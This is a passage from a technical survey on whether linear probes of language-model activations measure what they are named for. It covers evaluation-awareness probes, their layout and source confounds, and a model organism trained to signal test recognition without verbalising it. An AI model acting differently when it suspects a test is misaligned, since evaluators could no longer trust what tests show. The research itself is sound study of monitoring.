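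The probe's mistakes also suggest that it responds to layout or genre. It gave test-like scores to real requests that resembled maths problems, such as one to find the non-repeating elements in a list of numbers. When Nguyen and colleagues applied the probe to four sets of deception tests, it classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each set as test-like. They suggest that such tests already look artificial to models. But the set with 94% classified as test-like consists of multiple-choice questions with instructions for formatting the answer, so layout could also explain that figure.

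### Crossing layout with context

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tests the effect of layout in Llama 3.1 8B with four sets of prompts that cross layout with context. Two sets form the usual contrast between benchmark questions and chat requests. The other two reverse the pairing of layout and context.

| Layout | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test knowledge, science and maths | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
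| Conversational | First turns of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning test | Requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, did the rewriting. For example, it turned suitable requests into questions with four options, without mentioning a test. Devbunova removed the filled-in "Answer:" field that some rewrites contained. A probe trained on the usual contrast classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before this change and 94–95% after it, so the leaked answers had reduced the measured effect of layout.

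Length was another possible confound, since the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median ShareGPT request had 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and matched each bin with the same number of ShareGPT requests, which left 1,076 prompts per set. This matching covers only the usual contrast; the rewritten requests were slightly longer than the others, and the MuTual turns were shorter.

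The probes used logistic regression on the activation at the last token. The table shows the percentage of each set that the probes classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Training sets | Benchmark questions | MuTual turns | ShareGPT requests | Rewritten ShareGPT requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ShareGPT requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

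The first probe sorted the prompts almost entirely by layout, and the results at other layers were similar. Formal wording doesn't explain this. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ShareGPT requests in an academic tone but kept their free-form layout, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation.

This is strong evidence against training a probe only on benchmark questions and chat requests. It applies less directly to Nguyen and colleagues' preferred probe, whose training examples all had the same layout.

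### What the repaired probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept of evaluation context, but the published experiments do not rule out another explanation. Every deployment prompt, rewritten or not, comes from ShareGPT, and every evaluation prompt comes from somewhere else. A probe that detected only whether a prompt came from ShareGPT could classify all four sets correctly.

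The additive example from earlier makes this explicit. Let c be the vector that an evaluation context adds to the activation, f the vector for benchmark layout, and s the vector for coming from a source other than ShareGPT. In the usual contrast all three change together, so the difference in means is

w = c + f + s.

With four sets of equal size, half the prompts in each class have benchmark layout, so f cancels:

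w = c + s.

Using every layout in every context removes layout from the contrast, but context (c) and source (s) still vary together. Replacing a ShareGPT request with a similar one from another collection would therefore change the score by c·s + |s|², even though the context would still be deployment.

A logistic regression probe may succeed without a feature that the two evaluation sets share. If the four sets form tight clusters whose centres do not lie in one plane, a linear probe can separate any two of them from the other two. To check this, one could train a control probe to group the benchmark questions with the plain ShareGPT requests, and the MuTual turns with the rewritten requests. If the control probe did about as well as the repaired probe on held-out prompts, the repaired probe's accuracy would show only that a linear probe can tell the four sets apart.

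Authorship and length are also cues. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the deployment prompts in benchmark layout and none of the evaluation prompts. Within each layout, the deployment prompts tend to be longer.

The MuTual set is a particularly weak example of evaluation. Devbunova used only the first turn of each dialogue and describes the set as an approximation. Without the rest of the dialogue and the candidate replies, little in the prompt suggests a test. The first probe's 0% on this set may therefore be reasonable, and the repaired probe's 100% may come from recognising the style of MuTual dialogues.

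Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. The repaired probe should fail this way if it had learned to recognize the sources in its training set. But the model may also treat a bare harmful request as real use, so there may have been no evaluation awareness to detect. A better check would use new sources for both classes. These would include WildChat, another collection of real user conversations, both in its original form and rewritten in benchmark layout.

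Devbunova acknowledges that the study tests only one model, uses only linear probes and relies on proxy datasets. The paper does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

### Layout as evidence of a test

The labels in the crossed design record where each prompt came from, but the model may classify the prompt differently. Few people type four-option questions into a chatbot, so a model could reasonably classify a ShareGPT request rewritten in that format as a test.

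In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues had models classify the prompts in these four sets as evaluation or deployment. The best model had an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B, the model Devbunova probed, scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491 on these prompts. In benchmark layout, it recognised more than 90% of the evaluation prompts but almost none of the deployment prompts. Its answers therefore depended on layout, much as the first probe's output did.

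*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 27B to add a section sign (§) to its reply when it recognised an evaluation, without discussing the evaluation in its reasoning. The sign appeared in replies to 99.7% of MMLU questions but only 5.0% of HarmBench requests. It was most common on benchmarks with structured answer formats, which the original model often described as test questions.

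Layout is a confound if the probe is meant to detect where a prompt came from. But if it is meant to detect whether the model classifies the prompt as a test, layout may be one of the cues for that classification, and removing its influence entirely could make the probe less accurate.

Nayan and colleagues argue that models also represent evaluation in a way that does not depend on format. They rewrote prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at classifying them from 0.575 to 0.338. A probe trained on the original prompts still kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. But the rewrites preserved the prompts' meaning, so the probe could still have used differences in subject matter between synthetic questions and real requests.

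### Sixteen pairs of prompts

Another way to control for layout is to give the model the same task twice and change only the framing. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 such pairs written by Hua and colleagues in 2025. One prompt in a pair might begin "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". Heidari and colleagues took the difference in means at the last token in six models of 7 to 49 billion parameters.

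They then tested the directions on 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and 100 from WildChat. In every model, at least one layer had an AUROC above 0.7. Other layers scored lower, and some, especially in the Olmo models, fell below chance. Random directions stayed close to 0.5, but choosing the best layer after seeing the results favours the trained direction.

Unlike the four-set design, the matched pairs remove differences in task, topic and source from the training data. However, MASK and WildChat still differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate the direction because the training pairs are matched. Matching helps, but as the additive example showed, a direction learned from balanced data can still overlap with the vector for a confound such as style. A test set in which style and evaluation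 vary together can't reveal this overlap.

The result for Nemotron 49B depended on the read position. At the last token, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in the rest. When the researchers averaged the score over all prompt tokens, the AUROC was about 0.55 to 0.6 in the early layers and about 0.3 in the middle and late ones. An AUROC of 0.3 means the direction usually ranked the honesty tests as more deployment-like than the real conversations. A threshold set on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, another benchmark, also gave below-chance accuracy on MASK. Heidari and colleagues think the separation is real but that its sign depends on the benchmark. If so, the averaged score does not measure a general concept of evaluation in that model.

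Researchers using matched pairs can also choose the framing. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* combined six evaluation framings with six deployment framings around identical tasks. Across four Qwen2.5 models, changing only the deployment framing moved the correlation between probe score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. Results from a single framing therefore can't show whether larger models are more aware of tests.

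### Steering without reliable detection

Heidari and colleagues also steered four models with their directions on MASK prompts, and a language-model judge rated from 0 to 3 how clearly each reply showed awareness of being tested. Steering towards evaluation raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo3 32B. In Qwen3 32B the effect was irregular and some replies were empty. They report no control that steered with random directions. Because the training prompts mention evaluators, the direction could also make a model talk about tests without making it treat the prompt as one.

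Without steering, the probe's score hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. The correlation was below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them it was weaker than the random baseline. However, at least 93.9% of replies were rated 0, so there was little variation to predict.

Donnelly and colleagues had a more useful label for each prompt, because their model marked its own replies with a section sign. They built a direction from the same 16 pairs in the original Qwen model and applied it to the trained model. The AUROCs below measure how well the direction predicted the section sign from the activation just before the model began to reason.

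| Prompts | AUROC for predicting the sign | Replies with the sign | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| BBH, a reasoning benchmark | 0.931 | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 4.8% | 45.7% | 0.0% |

The direction predicted the sign only on BBH, where the prompt's first word ("Answer" or "Make") was enough to predict it with an AUROC of 0.973. On the other three sets, the direction predicted the sign at close to chance, but steering with it still changed how often the sign appeared.

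The model was using information about its situation that the probe did not recover. When Donnelly and colleagues added a statement to the system prompt that the interaction was not an evaluation, the share of replies to MMLU questions that showed the sign fell from 99.7% to 0.1%. The 16 pairs mention an evaluator explicitly, but the model may recognise most tests from their layout, and may do so through a different direction or only once it starts to reason.

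## Sentiment and occupation probes with a known second attribute

It is hard to change whether a prompt looks like a test, or whether a request is harmful, without changing anything else. Klein therefore studied probes for simpler attributes, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. Each text also has a label for a second attribute, such as whether the review praises the food, and many texts have an edited version in which only that second attribute should differ. These edits let Klein measure how far a confound moves a probe's score, and test whether equally accurate probes differ as much in practice as two probes with perfect scores can in theory.

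### Four pairs of attributes

| Texts | Target | Confound | Link in ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | The two opinions usually agree |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 85% of surgeons are men and 91% of nurses are women |
| Amazon reviews | Negative or positive | Contains a negation, such as "not" | In 64% of negative and 30% of positive reviews |
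| Amazon reviews | Negative or positive | Refers to the writer, as in "I" or "my" | In 66% of negative and 68% of positive reviews |

The restaurant reviews come from the CEBaB dataset. According to *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), human annotators edited 2,299 original reviews to change one opinion at a time, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. In one pair printed in *CEBaB* (2022), the food goes from "average" to "above average" while the service stays "terrible". The biographies come from the data that *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) used to study gender bias in occupation classifiers. Klein had a language model swap each subject's pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. The same model paraphrased the Amazon reviews, for example replacing "doesn't work" with "fails" to remove a negation.

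Klein averaged the activations of Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B over all tokens of a text at each of seven depths, and trained ten standard probes at each depth: a difference in means, five logistic probes with different penalties on large weights, and four probes based on partial least squares, which combines a few directions that vary together with the target. This gave 70 probes per setting, each fitted to three samples of 2,000 texts.

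Klein also resampled the training data to control the correlation. Klein compared ρ values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, where ρ is again the probability that the confound matches the target. At 0.5, the opinions of food and service are independent.

### Measuring the pull of a confound

Suppose a service probe gives eight reviews the following scores.

| | Food praised | Food criticised |
|---|---|---|
| Service praised | 9 and 6 | 7 and 4 |
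| Service criticised | 5 and 2 | 3 and 0 |

Let T be 1 if a review praises the service, and N be 1 if it praises the food. The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC for T. There are 16 pairs of one review praising the service and one criticising it. The probe ranks one pair wrongly (4 and 5), so its AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. Klein weights the four groups as in the training data. At ρ = 0.9, each of the two misranked reviews carries 5% of the weight of its class, so their pair has a weight of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and the AUROC rises to 0.9975.

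Klein's second measure holds the target fixed and asks how well the score predicts the confound:

leakage = ½(|A₁ − 0.5| + |A₀ − 0.5|)

where A₁ is the AUROC for N among reviews with T = 1, and A₀ is the same for T = 0. Among the reviews that praise the service, the probe ranks three of the four possible pairs by their opinion of the food (9 above 7, 9 above 4 and 6 above 4). The same happens among the others, so A₁ and A₀ are both 0.75 and the leakage is 0.25.

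The third measure is the AUROC for T on only those reviews where T and N disagree. Here 7 and 4 should rank above 5 and 2, and three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. This is a stress test rather than a measure of validity, because a score that fell whenever a review praised the food would be perfect on these reviews without having anything to do with service.

The last measure, sensitivity, uses the edits:

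sensitivity = average change in s when only N goes from 0 to 1 ÷ (average s for T = 1 − average s for T = 0).

The average scores for the two target classes are 6.5 and 2.5, a gap of 4. Suppose someone rewrites the four reviews that criticise the food so that they praise it, and their scores rise by 3, 2, 2 and 1. The average rise is 2, and dividing it by the gap gives a sensitivity of 0.5. Changing the food opinion therefore moves the "service" score halfway from one service class to the other. Since increases and decreases can cancel in this average, Klein also reports the average absolute change.

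### Checking the edits

The sensitivity means little if an edit also changes the target. Klein had two language models judge every pair of texts without knowing which one was the edited version or which attribute should differ. For the restaurant reviews and biographies, Klein kept an edit only if both judges found that the confound had changed and the target had not, with no other major change in meaning and no loss of fluency. For the Amazon reviews, Klein used word lists to check the change in the confound, and the judges also had to agree that the opinion was as strong as before. Both judges accepted 93% of the gender edits, 68% of the first-person edits, 58% of the negation edits and 41% of the food edits.

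The judges often disagreed, mainly because one was much stricter, so Klein tested them on edits with planted errors. Both judges accepted at most 10% of the texts with a reversed opinion, a different occupation or garbled words. They accepted texts with subtler errors more often. Two other language models read a sample of the accepted edits and marked 12% to 22% of the negation edits as wrong, including one that turned "one-of-a-kind" into "not ordinary".

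Some confounds are hard to edit this way. Klein also tried a toxicity probe with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the confound, but the judges accepted only 13% of the swaps that replaced these groups with Christians or straight people. In a comment about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple, for example, making the couple straight also changes the claim.

A score might also move because any rewriting disturbs it. Researchers check for this with placebo tests. As *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains, they look for the effect where it should be absent, and if it appears there too, they doubt the original result. Klein's placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms and typically moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the class gap. This is a rather weak control for the restaurant reviews, because the human annotators changed much more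 of the text than the synonym swaps did.

### Equal accuracy, unequal sensitivity

Klein called a probe equivalent to the most accurate one if a 90% confidence interval for the difference in their AUROCs lay within 0.01 of zero. The table gives the results for ρ = 0.9, with Qwen's figure first and Gemma's second.

| Probe and confound | Best AUROC | Equivalent probes, out of 70 | Sensitivity of the equivalent probes |
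|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.966; 0.979 | 9; 8 | 0.54–0.83; 0.25–0.63 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.998; 0.998 | 65; 61 | 0.09–0.42; 0.11–0.33 |
| Sentiment, negation | 0.992; 0.994 | 45; 60 | 0.03–0.12; 0.02–0.11 |
| Sentiment, first person | 0.993; 0.994 | 27; 49 | 0.11–0.22; 0.06–0.25 |

Nearly all the occupation probes for Qwen classified occupations almost perfectly, but swapping the subject's gender shifted some probes' scores by 9% of the distance between surgeons and nurses and others' by 42%. Averaging over tokens does not explain this spread. When Klein read Qwen's activations at the last token, as many refusal probes do, the shift still ranged from 10% to 74% among the most accurate occupation probes.

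Among probes within 0.05 of the best AUROC, the more accurate ones were often less sensitive, but not consistently enough to justify choosing a probe for a new concept by accuracy. The rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 for Gemma's service probes to +0.38 for its occupation probes, and five of the eight correlations were clearly negative. These correlations are uncertain because many of the 70 probes are variants of one another.

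A strong response to the target doesn't show that a probe is insensitive to the other attribute either. When Klein edited the service opinion instead of the food opinion, the outputs of the most accurate service probes all moved by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap, as they should, but their sensitivities to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed the gap between accuracy and validity differently in *Probing the Probes*, using 148 concepts in an image classifier. They trained a probe for a concept such as "horse", collected images without horses that it misclassified as horses, and trained a second probe using those images as positive examples. The second probe was trained without any images of horses, yet probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy on the real concepts, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. Part of this similarity follows from the procedure,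 since the first probe selected the second one's examples. Still, features that merely accompany the concept were enough to produce most of the ordinary probes' advantage over chance.

### What happens when the training correlation changes

The next table shows how sensitivity depends on ρ in Qwen. It covers all probes with an AUROC within 0.01 of the best, a slightly looser standard than statistical equivalence.

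| Probe and confound | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.02 to 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.89 |
| Occupation, gender | −0.04 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Sentiment, negation | −0.06 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Sentiment, first person | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.11 to 0.25 |

Decorrelating the training data removed nearly all of the directional effect except in the service probes. The model and the edits were the same at every ρ, so the correlation in the probe's training data must have produced most of the sensitivity.

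The first-person results support this most directly. Positive and negative reviews mention the writer about equally often, so the model has no obvious reason to associate first person with sentiment. Yet after training at ρ = 0.9, the typical sensitivity to first person was 0.12 to 0.17, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for negation, which does accompany negative reviews. These figures exaggerate the difference. Removing a negation can sharpen an opinion, as when "not good" becomes "bad", so negation edits moved scores slightly in the opposite direction even after decorrelated training. Relative to decorrelated training, sensitivity rose by 0.09 to 0.11 for negation and by 0.11 to 0.16 for first person.

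Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use a confound even when the target's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. When a line can separate the data, logistic regression without a penalty moves towards the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. If the confound also separates those examples, giving the confound some weight increases their distance from the boundary, so the probe uses it.

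Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences labelled for sentiment, topic, voice and tense, varied the correlation between positive sentiment and scientific topics, and found that probes still identified each concept well up to a correlation of 0.5. They suggest that with a suitable method, correlated concepts may not be a concern unless the correlation is nearly complete. For two balanced attributes the correlation is 2ρ − 1, so Klein's ρ values of 0.7 and 0.9 correspond to correlations of 0.4 and 0.8. Three of Klein's four settings agree with Mueller and colleagues, showing modest effects at 0.4; the exception is the service probes.

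The two studies also measure different things. Mueller and colleagues correlated the probe's score with the correct label, which is a lenient test. If T and N are balanced and independent in the test data, the score T + 0.4N has a correlation of 0.93 with T, even though changing N alone moves the score by 40% of the gap between T's classes.

### Overlapping directions

The service probes remained somewhat sensitive to food at ρ = 0.5 because the model's directions for the two opinions overlap. Balancing the training data does not remove this overlap, as the additive example showed. If the target and confound vectors, t and n, have the same length, the sensitivity of a difference in means equals the cosine between them. Klein measured cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 between the service and food directions. A prediction based on this geometry came within 0.11, on average, of the observed sensitivity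 of the difference-in-means probes. Perhaps both directions partly represent whether the reviewer had a good or a bad time overall.

Logistic probes can sometimes put less weight on the shared part, and in the restaurant reviews they were much less sensitive than the differences in means. But in Klein's simulation with heavy noise, increasing the overlap raised the sensitivity of every standard probe by more than 0.8, while AUROC changed by at most 0.03.

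The signed average also understates the remaining effect, because changes in opposite directions can cancel. In Qwen, after decorrelated training, food edits moved service scores by a typical net amount of 0.07, but individual changes were typically 0.25 in size, so the score for a single review could still be well off.

### Erasing the confound

A researcher who has labels for the confound can remove its direction from the activations before training the probe. But with ρ = 0.9 and balanced classes, the average activations for reviews that praise the food and reviews that criticise it differ by n + 0.8t, so erasing that difference also removes part of the signal for service. Comparing only reviews with the same opinion of the service gives n alone. Klein erased the differences found within each service class, then trained a logistic probe on what was left.

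*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses chest X-rays to measure how much harm the wrong choice does. The target was a collapsed lung and the confound was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Any accurate score for the condition must therefore be higher on average for images with a tube. The erasure method from *LEACE* (2023) makes the two averages equal, which necessarily distorts a linear probe's score for the condition.

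| Activations | AUROC for a collapsed lung, linear probe | AUROC for a tube among images with the same diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.907 | 0.870 |
| Overall difference erased | 0.731 | 0.771 |
| Within-diagnosis differences erased | 0.865 | 0.767 |

Erasing the overall difference reduced accuracy four times as much and hid the tube no better. Neither method removed all trace of the tube, as shown in the last column, which uses the better of a linear and a nonlinear classifier. These are image models, but the argument about averages applies to any activations.

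In Klein's experiments, erasure cut the sensitivity of Qwen's logistic occupation probe from 0.22 to 0.07 and of its first-person sentiment probe from 0.17 to 0.07, with almost no loss of AUROC. The service probe's sensitivity fell from 0.83 to 0.34. If the food edits moved the activations only along the erased directions, sensitivity would have dropped to zero, so the edits must also change something else that affects the probe's output. Other work on the same biographies suggests one way this can happen. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, found two subspaces in BERT, an older language model, that each retained as much gender information as the full activations. After they removed one, a probe could still detect gender in what remained.

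Erasure can also discard useful signal when the directions overlap. If t and n have a cosine of 0.8, removing n leaves only 60% of the length of t.

### Selecting probes on disagreeing cells

A researcher can instead keep the ordinary probes and change how one is selected. Researchers usually pick the probe with the highest AUROC on all the development data. Klein compared this with using AUROC on only the development texts where target and confound disagree. On those texts the confound pushes the score in the wrong direction, so probes that depend on it less tend to rank higher. This method requires confound labels for the development data but no edited texts. The table gives the sensitivity of the chosen probe at ρ = 0.9, again with Qwen first and Gemma second.

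| Probe and confound | Chosen by ordinary accuracy | Chosen on disagreeing texts | The same, with erased probes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69; 0.41 | 0.54; 0.26 | 0.34; 0.11 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22; 0.24 | 0.13; 0.14 | 0.03; 0.02 |
| Sentiment, negation | 0.04; 0.04 | 0.04; 0.03 | 0.00; 0.00 |
| Sentiment, first person | 0.17; 0.10 | 0.11; 0.08 | 0.07; 0.04 |

Average AUROC fell by at most 0.012 for the standard probes and 0.007 for the erased ones. It fell further for the toxicity probes, by about 0.035 with the full method. Selection alone leaves a service probe that still moves by about half of the class gap in Qwen, because all 70 candidates were trained on the same correlated data. Choosing the probe with the least leakage was less reliable and increased sensitivity to negation.

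Both remedies require someone to identify and label the confound. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy that works without those labels. Penalising large weights makes a probe favour directions in which activations vary a lot, because a small weight there is enough to change the score. A confound may lie along such a direction. Whitening removes this preference by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It improved robustness on standard benchmarks, but it does not remove the correlation between the confound and the target. In the paper's theoretical model, if the confound matches the target in 90% of the training data, a whitened probe gives the confound about 2% of the target's weight when the noise is a tenth as large as the signal. This rises to 59% when the noise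 is as large as the signal.

### From attributes of a text to processes in a model

Each of Klein's tests covers one named confound, so an occupation probe that ignores gender could still track the length of the biography or the prestige of the hospital. The results come from linear probes in two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. Nearly all the evidence for the quality of the edits comes from other language models.

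The method is also harder to apply to refusal or inhibition. Opinions about service and food are properties of a text, so a reader can label them and an editor can change one at a time. Refusal is the model's behaviour, so rewriting a harmless request to make it harmful may change both the confound (harmfulness) and the target (refusal). Keeping only the pairs in which the model's decision stayed the same would fix this, but it would favour mild or ambiguous requests, on which a probe's sensitivity might differ from its sensitivity on plainly harmful ones. For inhibition, even the label is uncertain, because neither the prompt nor the reply shows whether the model withheld anything.

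## Choosing controls and testing an "inhibition" probe

To test an "inhibition" probe, a researcher needs prompts in which withholding, conflict and preparation vary separately. Ordinary data contain few such prompts, so the researcher has to write them and then choose controls for whatever still varies together. No single control validates a label, because each one rules out only some of the other interpretations.

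### What each control excludes

| Control | Reading it excludes | Reading it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs: the same task with two framings | The score tracks topic or source | It tracks the wording of the framings |
| Crossed design: every combination of label and confound | It tracks the crossed confound because the two went together in training | It tracks something nobody crossed, such as who wrote the prompts |
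| Single-attribute edits: only the confound changes | It moves with that confound | It moves with another confound, or the edit changed more than intended |
| Erasure: the confound's direction removed before training | It uses the confound along the removed direction | It uses the confound along another direction |
| Common read position: all activations from the same kind of token | It reflects differences between tokens | It reflects either the request or the coming reply, since one token can hold both |
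| Frozen probe: one direction for all conditions | A difference between conditions comes from refitting | The direction had the wrong name from the start |
| Untrained model: the same probe on a random network | Word frequencies alone explain the score | It tracks some other property that the model learned |
| Random directions or shuffled labels | Almost any direction would do as well | It tracks any real property that goes with the label |
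| Intervention with opposite predictions | The name whose prediction fails | A third name that makes the same prediction as the winner |

Baselines, frozen probes and a common read position guard against artefacts of the method, but a direction for either "harmfulness" or "refusal" would pass these checks. Crossed designs, edits and interventions such as Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task can distinguish the two, because they include cases where each name implies a different result. It therefore makes sense to list the rival names first and to find, for each pair, at least one prompt where the expected results differ.

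Baselines are still worth running early, because they take little work and many published scores don't beat them. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* rebuilt a published evaluation-awareness direction after randomly flipping which side of each training pair counted as "evaluation". The flipped directions carry no consistent information about evaluation, yet across eight combinations of model and prompt format, their average scores ranged from 70% to 116% of the published ones. This is partly because the published statistic takes the best score from several dozen layers, which gives even a meaningless direction many chances to score well.

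Even if a probe beats a baseline, the model may not use the probe's direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested directions for capitulation (giving up an answer) by ablating one in each of three models. Ablating the directions with validation scores of 0.632 and 0.710 changed nothing, although the one that scored 0.632 had comfortably beaten a shuffled-label baseline. Ablating the third, which scored 0.778, reduced capitulation by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish how high a validation score must be for ablation to have an effect.

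A crossed design is the best place to start when testing an inhibition probe. A researcher can vary the conditions that should make inhibition necessary, but can't be sure that editing a prompt made the model inhibit.

### A prompt with three changeable words

The design below crosses three factors, each with a value of 0 or 1:

- W: the model must withhold an answer that the question calls for.
- C: a strong answer competes with the reply "pass".
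- P: the prompt warns in advance that withholding may be necessary.

A prompt with all three factors set to 1 could read: "You may have to withhold the next answer. What colour is grass? Many players choose to pass. If the shape is a square, answer in one word. If the shape is a circle, write 'pass'. The shape is a circle. Write your reply now."

Changing one word switches one factor:

| Factor | Sentence | Word for 0 | Word for 1 |
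|---|---|---|---|
| W | "The shape is a …" | square (the model answers) | circle (the model writes "pass") |
| C | "What colour is …?" | paint (many answers are plausible) | grass ("green" is the obvious answer) |
| P | "You may have to … the next answer." | explain | withhold |

Every prompt includes the sentence about other players to give "pass" some support. When the question is about grass, "green" and "pass" then compete even if the shape allows an answer. In that case the model gives the answer it would have given anyway, so there is conflict, but the model doesn't hold back the expected answer. When the question is about paint and the shape is a circle, the model doesn't answer, but it had no strong answer to hold back.

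Half of the warned prompts should call for an answer, so that the warning doesn't predict the shape of the response. The comparison sentence warns about explaining, so P measures readiness to withhold and not just readiness for an unusual instruction. A full experiment would need hundreds of questions in matched pairs, such as "What is the opposite of hot?", which has an obvious answer, and "What is the opposite of lunch?", which doesn't.

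A researcher should confirm that the competing answers are strong by asking each question without the rule and recording the probability of the most likely answer, as Rana did for forbidden words. Written tasks can produce strong competitors without asking the model to withhold a reply. *CogBattery* (2026) gave language models written versions of psychological tests, including the Stroop task, in which a colour word can name a different colour from the one the participant should report. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when the two colours matched to 55.5% when they didn't, compared with a fall from 97.6% to 92.5% in people. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found a similar drop with strings such as BBCBB, where only the middle letter counts and the outer letters call for a different response. Accuracy was nearly perfect when all the letters called for the same response and about 40%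 to 60% when they didn't.

A plain go/no-go task is less useful. In *CogBattery*, none of the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters responded on a no-go trial, while people responded on 21.4% of them. This result doesn't show whether the models suppressed a response each time or never had a tendency to make one.

### Where to read the activation

Every prompt ends with the same sentence and the same template tokens, so the probe can read the last template token before the reply. If the prompts ended on "circle" or "square", their final words would differ between conditions, as they did in Ramnauth and Scassellati's white-bear prompts. Averaging over the whole prompt would also include the three words that change.

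To compare models, the researcher should define the token position by its function, not by its distance from the end. Jayabahu points out that the header before the model's reply takes more tokens in Llama's template than in Gemma's, so the third token from the end can be a different kind of token in each. The researcher should also report results for every layer, and for a second common position if the last token carries little information, as it did in one of Heidari and colleagues' models.

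### Checks on length, wording and difficulty

The one-word changes keep the number of words constant, but a tokenizer may split "withhold" into more tokens than "explain". The researcher should therefore count tokens and replace any word that changes the count.

Wording is harder to control. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* trained a classifier on only the words in each prompt. The classifier separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, and did equally well at separating the harmful and harmless instructions that Arditi and colleagues used. Prompt length alone gave AUROCs of 0.595 and 0.799, respectively. A high probe score on data like these is therefore weak evidence that the probe measures anything beyond vocabulary.

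In the shape design, half of the prompts should reverse the rule so that a circle means "answer", much as Schaum and colleagues swapped the colours of their stop and continue signals between participants. Each shape then means "pass" equally often, and a classifier that only counts words can't predict W. It could still detect C from "grass" and "paint", and P from "withhold" and "explain". The test set should therefore use questions and warnings that didn't appear in training.

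The whole prompt also needs several versions. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* estimates that ranking models reliably on evaluation awareness would take about nine pairs of framings, even under a generous assumption about how much the models differ. Adding questions within a single framing barely helps. The versions can differ in more than phrasing. Lindsey told Claude models to think or not to think about a word, and also tried telling them they would be rewarded or punished for thinking about it. Likewise, the prompt could state the shape rule as a one-point penalty for answering after a circle instead of as an order.

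Researchers should also check for shortcuts by writing the simplest rule that could solve the task. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes an early version of a control task that was supposed to require a chain of deductions. Every false query named a category missing from the premises, so answering "true" whenever the queried word appeared there was correct on all 800 items, without any deduction.

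Difficulty needs its own check because passing on a question with an obvious answer may be the hardest case for the model. The researcher can compare error rates and the model's uncertainty about its reply across the eight cells, then add hard prompts with nothing to withhold, such as finding a word in a long list. Accuracy alone may not reveal the extra difficulty. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, both models had perfect scores on a recall task with lists of 8 and 48 words. If the probe's score also rises on the hard prompts, "task demand" remains a possible name for what it measures.

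Prompts where the model breaks the rule should stay in the data as a separate group. Discarding them would leave only the easier cases of withholding a strong answer.

### Reading the eight scores

Suppose a researcher trained a probe on the usual contrast, in which all three factors are 1 in one set and 0 in the other, then froze it and applied it to all eight cells. The average scores might look like those below, which are invented to illustrate the method.

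| Strong competitor (C) | Warning (P) | Model answers (W = 0) | Model withholds (W = 1) | Effect of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
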